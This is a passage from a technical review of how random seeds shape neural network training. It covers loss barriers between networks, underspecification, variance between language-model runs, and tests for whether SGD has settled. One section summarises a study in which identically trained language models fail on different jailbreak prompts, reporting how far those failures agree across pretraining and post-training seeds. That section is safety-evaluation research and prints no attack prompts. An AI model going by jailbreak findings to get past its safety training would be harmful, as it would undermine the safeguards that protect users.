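| Network | Data | Share of training before the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
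| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 networks by giving every copy a full-length training schedule after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The ImageNet figures come from test error. When the group measured training error instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 never became stable in the range they examined.

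These results support treating late branches as variation within a run, as in the section on R-hat, because copies that split after the outcome is fixed end up in the same region.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested how small a change to a network during training is enough to alter the outcome. The experiments removed all randomness from training, so that two copies of a network saw the same batches in the same order, and changed one copy once. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the two trained copies. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

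Two runs with the same seed may therefore still end in different regions. Graphics processors can round sums differently from one run to the next, and such a difference in the first few steps could plausibly separate the runs. Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by using a wider, shallower network and by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, but even both changes together did not remove the barriers.

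Fine-tuning is generally more stable than training from scratch because it starts from a trained network. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning even more stable for image classifiers, but not always for language models. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining, 2 million steps, gave larger barriers after fine-tuning than checkpoints from 20,000 and 200,000 steps. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems showed a similar effect. A heavily pretrained model therefore may not always fine-tune to the same solution.

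### Aligning hidden units first

Some barriers come only from labelling, as in the two-unit example, and renumbering the hidden units removes them. For a layer with weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$, the renumbered version is

$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i,$$

where $P_i$ is a matrix that reorders the units of layer $i$. The factor $P_{i-1}^{\top}$ undoes the reordering of the layer before, so the network's outputs do not change. Alignment means choosing the reorderings of one network that make it most similar to the other, and only then measuring the barrier.

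Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by SGD would have almost no barrier between them after the right reordering of their units. They had no efficient way to find that reordering, since a layer of 512 units has $512!$ possible orders. Ainsworth and colleagues then proposed three practical methods: matching units that respond similarly to the same data, minimizing the distance between the two sets of weights, and adjusting the reordering to lower the loss between the networks. In *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022) describe the results as support for the conjecture, but note that these methods are approximate and do not always find the best match. Their method allows partial matches during the search so it can use gradient descent.

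Aligning transformers, the architecture behind current language models, takes more than reordering. A transformer compares pieces of text by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, and applying the same rotation to both leaves the product unchanged, so each network has a continuous family of equivalents in addition to its reorderings. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for such symmetries and found straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models and between independently trained image transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) compares alignment methods on larger models. Simple weight matching did badly, and transforming both networks instead of just one gave the lowest barriers. In its summary of the field, *Optimizer-Induced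 Mode Connectivity* (2026) says that straight-line connections usually fail for raw weights but often appear once the symmetries are accounted for.

A barrier that remains after alignment may therefore mean that the networks are really different, or that the alignment was too crude. Kwok and colleagues faced this problem with their disturbed copies. Weight matching did not lower the barriers at all, and they argue that the copies had learned different functions. Their argument is reasonable, since weight matching usually helps at least a little with independently trained networks, and the copies' internal representations also became less alike as the barriers grew. But they acknowledge that a better method might have found a match.

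Since alignment does not change either network's outputs, any difference in behaviour remains even if the barrier is gone.

### Do barriers track behaviour?

The best evidence that they can comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their fine-tuning differed only in the data order and the initial weights of the final layer.

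A model can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever both sentences use the same words. This shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", because the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The HANS test set contains many pairs that share words, and a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores zero on the ones where the right answer is "no".

For each pair of models, the group measured the loss at every tenth of the straight line between them, using 512 ordinary examples. They took the largest barrier on any part of the line as the distance between the two models. They then sorted the models into two clusters by these distances, without using HANS.

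| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs that defeat the shortcut | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the HANS accuracy | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Barriers on ordinary data thus predicted how the models behaved on unusual data that was not used to sort them. Longer training did not merge the clusters. In a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the border tended to move to the better cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. The smaller cluster contained 12% of runs, so someone who trained only five models would have missed it about half the time.

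Based on the figures in the table, cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy, because accuracy varies widely within the larger cluster. The half-point gap in ordinary accuracy between the clusters is also two and a half times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so the smaller cluster may partly consist of slightly worse models. Juneja and colleagues reply that models with better ordinary accuracy tend to do worse on one part of HANS. They conclude that the clusters differ in their sensitivity to grammar and not in general quality.

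The pattern also depends on the model. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, formed no clear clusters. When the group trained BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest, the clusters mostly disappeared. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a barrier separated one of the 48 models from the others, but that model generalized better than all of them, so a barrier can show that a run is unusual without showing that it is worse.

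In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues deliberately produced the difference in behaviour. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and their accuracy fell sharply when it moved to a random position. Networks trained without the box ignored it. Loss stayed low along a simple curve between the two kinds of network but not along a straight line, even after the researchers aligned the hidden units.

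They conjecture that if two networks still have a barrier after allowing for all symmetries, the networks must rely on different features of the input, but they prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. They also point out that networks can rely on different features without having a barrier between them. For example, suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data and the correct output is their common value. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. Any weighted average of the two also fits the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier, but the models disagree on every new input where the features differ.

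In a more practical test, they took networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. After ordinary fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates, there was no loss barrier on the straight line between each network and its starting point, and the networks still depended on the box. They then added one term to the loss that rewards a barrier between the old network and the new one, and another that makes the network represent images with and without the box similarly.

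| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced at random | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, a high score means the network follows the box and ignores the picture. The second term targets the box directly, so the improvement is not all due to the barrier, although the group found that both terms mattered. The first column shows how safety tests that use only clean data can mislead. The network scores 75.7% without the box and seems fine, but it still relies on the box when one is present. A negligible barrier between it and the original network would have been a reason for suspicion.

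Curved paths give no such warning. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curve of nearly constant ordinary loss between a model that used the shortcut and one that did not, but models along the curve did badly on HANS. If a curve joins almost any two networks, its existence gives almost no information about whether they behave alike.

### Why a sampler might not follow the path

A sampler can be unable to follow a curved path even when the loss along it looks flat on a plot. The posterior depends on the total loss over the training set, and a rise too small to see in the average loss can be large in the total. The curved paths therefore don't establish that the posterior has a single mode or that a sampler could reach all of it.

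Take 50,000 training examples and a barrier of 0.01 nats per example, where a nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms. Such a barrier means that the probability of the correct answer typically falls by about 1%, for instance from 0.90 to 0.89. The total loss rises by $50{,}000 \times 0.01 = 500$. With a flat prior, the posterior density on top of the barrier is therefore lower by a factor of

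$$e^{500} \approx 10^{217}.$$

In the two-hump example, a factor of about $10^{21}$ was already enough to rule out a crossing. A long run might cross if the factor were about 22,000, but for that the barrier could be no higher than 0.0002 nats.

The threshold of 2 percentage points that Frankle and colleagues used is far more lenient. On 50,000 training examples, it allows 1,000 extra mistakes. Each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69 nats, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If both endpoint networks gave the correct classes probabilities near 1 on those examples, the total loss could rise by 690 nats or more between two networks that count as connected. This is not a criticism of the threshold for its original purpose, which was to detect whether training ends in the same broad region.

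Training may cross barriers that would stop a posterior sampler. Mandt and colleagues' formula gives SGD about 20 times the variance of the posterior at a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and a gradient noise variance of 1. If the noise were the same in every direction, the exponent would fall from 500 to about 26. This is still a factor of about $10^{11}$, and the factor grows as the learning rate shrinks.

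The time a sampler spends in a region depends on both the region's density and its volume. In a network with a million weights, a passage that was 0.05% wider in every direction would have $e^{500}$ times the volume, enough to cancel the barrier.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained image classifiers from different seeds, connected them with paths found by AutoNEB, and estimated how sharply the loss curves upward around each point on a path. The loss was often lower along the path than at its endpoints, but the curvature rose steeply in the interior, so the low-loss region was much narrower there than at either end.

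A toy version of their argument has one coordinate $y$ along the valley floor and one coordinate $x$ across it, with loss $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$. The floor is perfectly flat, since the loss is zero wherever $x = 0$. With noise of strength $T$, the valley has a width proportional to $\sqrt{T/g(y)}$, and the time spent at each $y$ is proportional to

$$p(y) \propto g(y)^{-1/2}.$$

(The paper's own formula leaves out the square root, which does not affect the argument.) If the curvature in the middle is four times that at the ends, the valley is half as wide there. One such direction has little effect on a walker, but with 100 of them it spends about $10^{-30}$ as much time per unit of length in the middle as at the ends, even though there is no loss barrier. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier.

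To see whether real training behaves this way, they started networks partway along a path and ran SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer endpoint, in one case even though the loss increased on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise caused it. In branching experiments like those of Frankle and colleagues, the curvature between the two copies also rose for some splits late enough that the loss no longer did.

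Without the correction every 15 steps, SGD left the path and moved in other directions, so the drift along the path is only part of what an unconstrained run would do. The group also acknowledges that AutoNEB finds a particular kind of path and that wider ones may exist. But they saw a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between connected networks, which makes it less likely that AutoNEB produced the effect.

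*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of delayed learning, gives an independent reason for caution. It reports how long training took to escape from a poor solution at different learning rates. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as it would for a particle that needs random kicks to get over a barrier. The barrier on the lowest-loss path was only about 0.003, but the escape times implied a far higher one, so measuring that path alone would have suggested a much quicker escape.

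Sommer and colleagues note that connectivity depends on the prior, the amount of data and the sampler, so a sampler may be unable to move between two modes even if an optimizer can construct a path between them. Conversely, a high barrier on the straight line between two draws does not prove that a chain is stuck, because the chain may have moved between them by a curved route, as Izmailov and colleagues believe theirs did.

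## What repeated training runs show

The most direct way to learn what else a recipe could have produced is to run it again with a new seed. Each run is an independent draw from the seed distribution, so the earlier doubts about samplers do not apply. The main difficulties are that runs are expensive and that tests of finished networks are noisy, so some of the gap between two scores may have nothing to do with training.

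### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The developer cannot use a held-out test to choose between these predictors, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one training returns.

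Failures after deployment can also come from misleading patterns in the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any network with the best possible score had to use them, and every seed should have produced the same defect. If the pipeline is underspecified, some seeds produce the defect and others don't, although their ordinary scores match. Retraining with new seeds can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

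D'Amour and colleagues trained each pipeline several times, changing only the seed or something equally minor, and checked that the ordinary scores agreed. They then ran stress tests, some of which compared scores across subgroups of the data. Others used data that differed from the training data, such as noisy photographs, or changed one aspect of an input to see whether the output changed as it should. They tested production-grade systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In every area, the stress-test results depended on choices that did not change the ordinary score.

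Few people could repeat the exercise for pretrained language models, because developers usually released only one copy. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differed in their initial weights and data order. They distinguish claims about an artifact (one particular set of weights) from claims about the procedure that produced it. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading test. Thousands of papers had therefore studied an artifact that was not quite typical of later attempts to reproduce it, though small differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap.

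The group also proposed a way to put error bars on claims about the training procedure. The analyst draws 25 seeds at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, resamples the test questions in the same way, and recomputes the average score. After many repetitions, the spread of these averages reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of seeds and questions.

### How language models diverge and reconverge

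Results from the fifty small language models of van der Wal and colleagues are mostly reassuring, because benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds for a given model size. The group flagged any run whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, and found two, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. This rule is crude, since chance alone can put a score that far from the mean, but these were also the only two runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). They are an easy case because the spikes are obvious in the loss curve.

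Training runs with different seeds agreed much less on individual answers than on average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size in more detail. They compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

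$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $s$. The divergence is zero only if the models make identical predictions. Averaged over 4,662 positions in a text collection, it went through four phases.

| Training steps | Differences between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nothing yet; all tokens are about equally likely |
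| 16 to 256 | Shrink sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grow sharply | To use context, with each seed doing so in its own way |
| From 2,000 | Shrink slowly, but only in the larger models | To use information from much earlier in the text |

The prediction loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from each other. The smallest models never came back together and finished about as far apart as they had started. The larger models had at most 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Averaging also obscures differences between tokens. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" or "of", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had at the beginning.

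Sampling chains can similarly agree too early, which is why R-hat can dip before they have converged. At step 256 the networks agree because they have learned little beyond word frequencies, so agreement between partly trained networks is poor evidence that the finished networks will agree.

### How much of the spread is measurement noise?

Suppose ten runs have test scores between 93.9% and 94.9%. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that the run with the highest score is usually not a better network than the others. He trained a small CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times for 64 passes through the data, and as many times for each of several shorter schedules.

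Across runs with the full schedule, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves to check whether some seeds gave better networks. If they did, runs that scored well on one half should also have scored well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best of them was no better than average.

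His explanation starts from single images. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, like separate coin flips, the error rate on $n$ images still varies between runs, with variance $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Only variance beyond this amount shows that some networks are better overall. Jordan proves that

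$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{variance of the test error}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error, meaning the error on an unlimited supply of similar images. R-hat's formula for $V$ works on the same principle.

For the full schedule, independent mistakes alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance in test scores was noise. Rerunning the recipe many times and keeping the best scorer would therefore have improved true accuracy very little.

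The runs still found different functions. The figure of 0.145 points implies that $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ averages about 0.021, so when two networks are compared, one is right and the other wrong on about 4.2% of the images, or roughly 420 of the 10,000. In Jordan's test set, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly, so whether a network gets that picture right depends heavily on the seed. As in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, these differences cancel out in the average score.

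In some cases, most of the variation between runs remains after correcting for noise. With only four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation in accuracy was 0.56 points, and the corrected estimate for true accuracy was 0.52. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The correction reduced the smaller model's standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21 points. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning was unstable, it reduced the standard deviation only from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so some seeds did produce much worse networks.

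The spread across seeds and the confidence interval for a single model measure different things, although comparing them is a common shortcut. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ten pretrained language models, each with 7 billion weights, that differed only in their initial weights. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.21 points, while the 95% interval for one model was ±0.93. On COPA, which has 100 questions, the figures were 2.15 and ±8.30. The interval allows for a different choice of questions, but all ten models answered the same ones, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out when seeds are compared. A seed spread well inside the interval could still come entirely from real differences between the models, and Jordan's formula is the right way to check.

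Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring models by the probability they give to the correct answer, instead of counting right and wrong answers, because this makes the mean score much larger relative to the spread of scores. But a steady score can still be uninformative. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the mean probability score was 347 times the standard deviation, although the models were only about as accurate as random guessing.

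Language models add another source of noise because they usually generate text by random sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 questions, where a single question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. A developer who retrained such a model and tested it once could easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of training. Averaging over repeated tests of the same network reduces this noise. Jordan's formula also removes it if several training runs are available, because the sampling noise on each question is independent of the noise on the others.

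### Does unfamiliar data widen the gap?

Jordan found a further exception when the test data differed from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. With the larger spread, a group of fifty runs would typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan does not know why the spread grows, but the result fits D'Amour and colleagues' account well.

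Evidence from more realistic data is less clear. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tumour images from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera. When comparing variation between runs, they left out two datasets whose shifted score came from a small subgroup and was naturally noisier. In the others, the standard deviation across repeated runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, which they regard as comparable.

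The figures show only that a shift need not make runs disagree much more, not that the runs agree. They are not corrected for test noise, and a spread of 2.0 points on familiar data is already large compared with Jordan's 0.149. Koh and colleagues suggest that their datasets may reduce underspecification because the training data come from many sources and a separate set of shifted data helps to choose the final model. This is plausible, since variety in the training data can rule out shortcuts, as relocating a few coins did for the game-playing agent described earlier.

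Fine-tuning runs that score almost the same on familiar data can differ much more on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clearly read English. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out speech of the same kind, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they spanned 8.57 points. The run that did best on the familiar kind of speech did worst on Common Voice.

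The group also tested whether the differences between runs were measurement noise. For each run, they measured inequality between accents as the ratio of the highest to the lowest group error rate. They then enlarged the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced the groups, one of which had contained only 51. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings became nine times smaller, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. More test data reduces measurement noise but not training variance, so this is good evidence that the runs really differed. However, the ratio was closely tied to overall accuracy, so its variation mostly reflected how well each run performed on Common Voice as a whole.

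Training on 960 hours of speech, including harder recordings, reduced the seed's influence on most measures of fairness. This fits Koh and colleagues' explanation, although Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of more speech from that of more varied speech. The spread across seeds grew slightly when training ran for three passes instead of one.

### Pretraining runs as chains

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a comparison of chains, an experiment with 150 language models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers used 25 data recipes, each a particular way of choosing and filtering the pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion weights each, pretrained from different seeds. They gave two copies of each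 model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts it should refuse.

For each prompt they recorded the share of responses that were not refusals. These shares make up a model's profile, and two models with similar profiles fail on the same prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt the shares are noisy, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The group removed this noise with a correction that Spearman published in 1904:

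$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning how strongly each would correlate with a fresh measurement of the same model. The group estimated them by splitting each model's responses in half and correlating the two halves. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of the full set is $2h/(1+h)$. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, the reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.77 between the models becomes 0.81.

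| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs (one data recipe only) | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Repeating only the post-training changes very little. Repeating the pretraining lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the pretraining text lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. At least for this family of models, random variation between pretraining runs affects which prompts get through more than the choice of pretraining text does.

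Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its own seed, with identical initial weights and data order. The three versions differed only in the hardware and software and in how the processors rounded their sums. They correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of that data recipe and 0.985 for copies of one run, so sharing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and copies. This fits the suspicion, raised by Kwok and colleagues' experiments, that rounding differences can make two runs diverge. A developer who loses a model's weights therefore cannot count on getting the same model back by retraining from its seed.

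The shares of variance for the overall rate of non-refusal look different. Among the 150 models, the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Within one data recipe, the pretraining run's share is therefore $32/(32+19)$, or about 63%. By the conversion given earlier, this implies

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.63}}\approx 1.64.$$

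Chang and colleagues did not calculate an R-hat, and the shares used to calculate this one are very uncertain. The shares' 95% intervals are 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. Combining the ends of the intervals in the two most extreme ways gives R-hat values from about 1.2 to 2.5, all far above 1.01.

A similar calculation works for the profiles. If we rescale every profile to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average squared difference between two of them is $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation. This is $2\times0.189$ for different pretraining runs of one data recipe and $2\times0.016$ for copies of one run. The square root of their ratio, about 3.4, is the analogue of R-hat. Pretraining runs therefore differ more clearly in which prompts they fail on than in how often they fail, and an overall failure rate would hide much of the disagreement.

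Zhong and colleagues found the opposite for BERT, where fine-tuning seeds mattered more. The two studies used different tasks and models. Chang and colleagues also removed the noise from sampling responses, and their post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples.

The automatic judge used to identify refusals made many mistakes. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while an audit suggested about 28%. Errors repeated on near-identical responses could inflate the agreement between copies of one run, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. With their labels, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs was 0.156, with a wide 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294. With the judge's labels, the gap on the same responses was 0.203. The gap also persisted with other safety data, and in models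 with 150 million and 300 million weights.

Safety testers usually examine one set of weights. When a prompt got past one of these models at least nine times in ten, it also worked that often against a copy from the same pretraining run 75% of the time, and against another run of the same data recipe 61% of the time. Using how often each prompt succeeded, Chang and colleagues could match all 75 pretraining runs to their second post-trained copies. With a random set of 50 prompts, the match was right 98% of the time. Part of what a tester learns from one model is therefore specific to its pretraining run and would need checking again after a new run.

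### Spotting an unusual run

Yang and Park's experiment suggests that good runs are hard to recognize early. They pretrained 278 small models on their city data, and the final pretraining losses all fell within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included two of those 15, about as many as random choice would give. Accuracy on familiar fine-tuning questions was also a poor guide, because most models did well on them whether or not they generalized.

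The difference lay inside the networks. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a good one on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Imitating the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at 0.07, even though the models' next-token predictions came to agree more often. So two pretrained networks can behave much alike and still respond very differently to the same further training, which an auditor who compares only their present outputs would miss.

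The pattern also appears outside artificial data. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across ten pretraining seeds of a language model with 410 million weights, each fine-tuned on questions that require combining two facts.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to test whether a network is typical of its training recipe. For a two-class classifier, they compute the gap between its scores for the two classes on every test example. Several runs of the recipe provide a reference distribution of these gaps, and a statistical test compares a new network's gaps with it. On a large test set, an ordinary test would reject almost any network because it detects trivial deviations from the reference. They therefore measure the fraction of examples one would have to discount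 before the new network fits the reference. A small fraction suggests that the network is typical.

The method uses more information than accuracy does because it accounts for the network's confidence. But it ignores which example received which output, so it needs to be used alongside a comparison of individual predictions.

### What repetition costs

One BERT run in Sellam and colleagues' collection took four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. For the ten models with 7 billion weights, Chang and colleagues put each run at about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Training all ten would take 1,000 of these processors about six days. Each model was trained on 210 billion tokens, and training on ten times as much text would take roughly ten times as many processor-hours.

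Most researchers therefore train once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports training its models with 3 billion weights on about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, which ruled out repeating every configuration. The group trained the configuration that mattered most to their conclusions with three seeds. The main gain appeared with all three, but the improvement in recalling passages word for word appeared with only two, so for that claim they relied on the pattern across other configurations.

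The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned commercial language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences between training methods before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. Its three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any difference they had been interpreting. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten at the usual 5% level takes about

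$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. Their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points means 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. These are rough figures, because three runs give only a vague idea of $\sigma$.

Accuracy varied between seeds mainly on logic questions, where a new seed could make a model answer "unknown" to statements it had previously recognized as true. But with all three seeds, the models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, whereas the original models never reasoned in Greek. One or two runs are enough to establish an effect that large and stable.

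In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) calculate how ignoring the seed affects comparisons between methods in medical imaging. They add the two methods' seed variances, $\delta_A^2$ and $\delta_B^2$, to the variance from the limited test set. If both seed standard deviations are 1 point, the standard error of the difference can't fall below about 1.4 points, however many patients the test includes. A method that appears to lead by 1 point would then have a 24% chance of being worse. They conclude that a lead has to exceed 3 points to be convincing.

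However, their estimate of 1 point comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases. If Jordan's argument is right, some of that spread is test noise, which their formula already counts in its other term. They acknowledge that they may be overstating the problem for large test sets. The principle still holds, but the seed variance should be corrected for test noise before it enters the formula.

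A developer who can repeat only a little of the training should usually repeat the stage that varies most. Using Chang and colleagues' variance shares, an estimate of a data recipe's failure rate from one pretraining run has a variance of 32 units, even with unlimited post-training seeds. With two pretraining runs and one post-training seed for each, the variance is $(32+19)/2$, or about 26 units.

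## Judging whether a single run has settled

Developers who train only once have to judge the run from its own losses, gradients and saved weights. They want to know whether it has reached stationarity, meaning that the weights keep moving but their distribution no longer changes from step to step. Split R-hat checks a sampling chain for stationarity by comparing the chain's two halves. Researchers have devised other tests for SGD, mostly to decide when to lower the learning rate.

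### Two phases of SGD

On a bowl-shaped loss, SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$ heads for the minimum $w_*$ (the transient phase) and then jitters around it (the stationary phase). Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe both phases with a standard bound on the distance from the minimum after $n$ steps:

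$$\mathbb E\,|w_n-w_*|^2 \;\le\; (1-\eta\mu)^n\,|w_0-w_*|^2+\frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the bowl and $\sigma^2$ bounds the gradient noise at the minimum. The first term is the influence of the starting point, which fades over roughly $1/(\eta\mu)$ steps. The second is the lasting effect of the noise. A higher learning rate makes the starting point's influence fade faster but makes the weights jitter more widely, so the best time to lower the rate is when the first term has become small. Nobody knows $w_*$ during training, so a practical test has to use something observable.

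### Comparing successive gradients

Pflug proposed such a test in 1983, and *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* (Chee and Toulis, 2017) developed it for SGD. At each step, the program computes the inner product of the current and previous batch gradients and adds it to a running sum. The product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. In the transient phase the products are mostly positive, so the sum grows. In the stationary phase they are negative on average, so the sum eventually falls below zero, and the program then treats the run as stationary.

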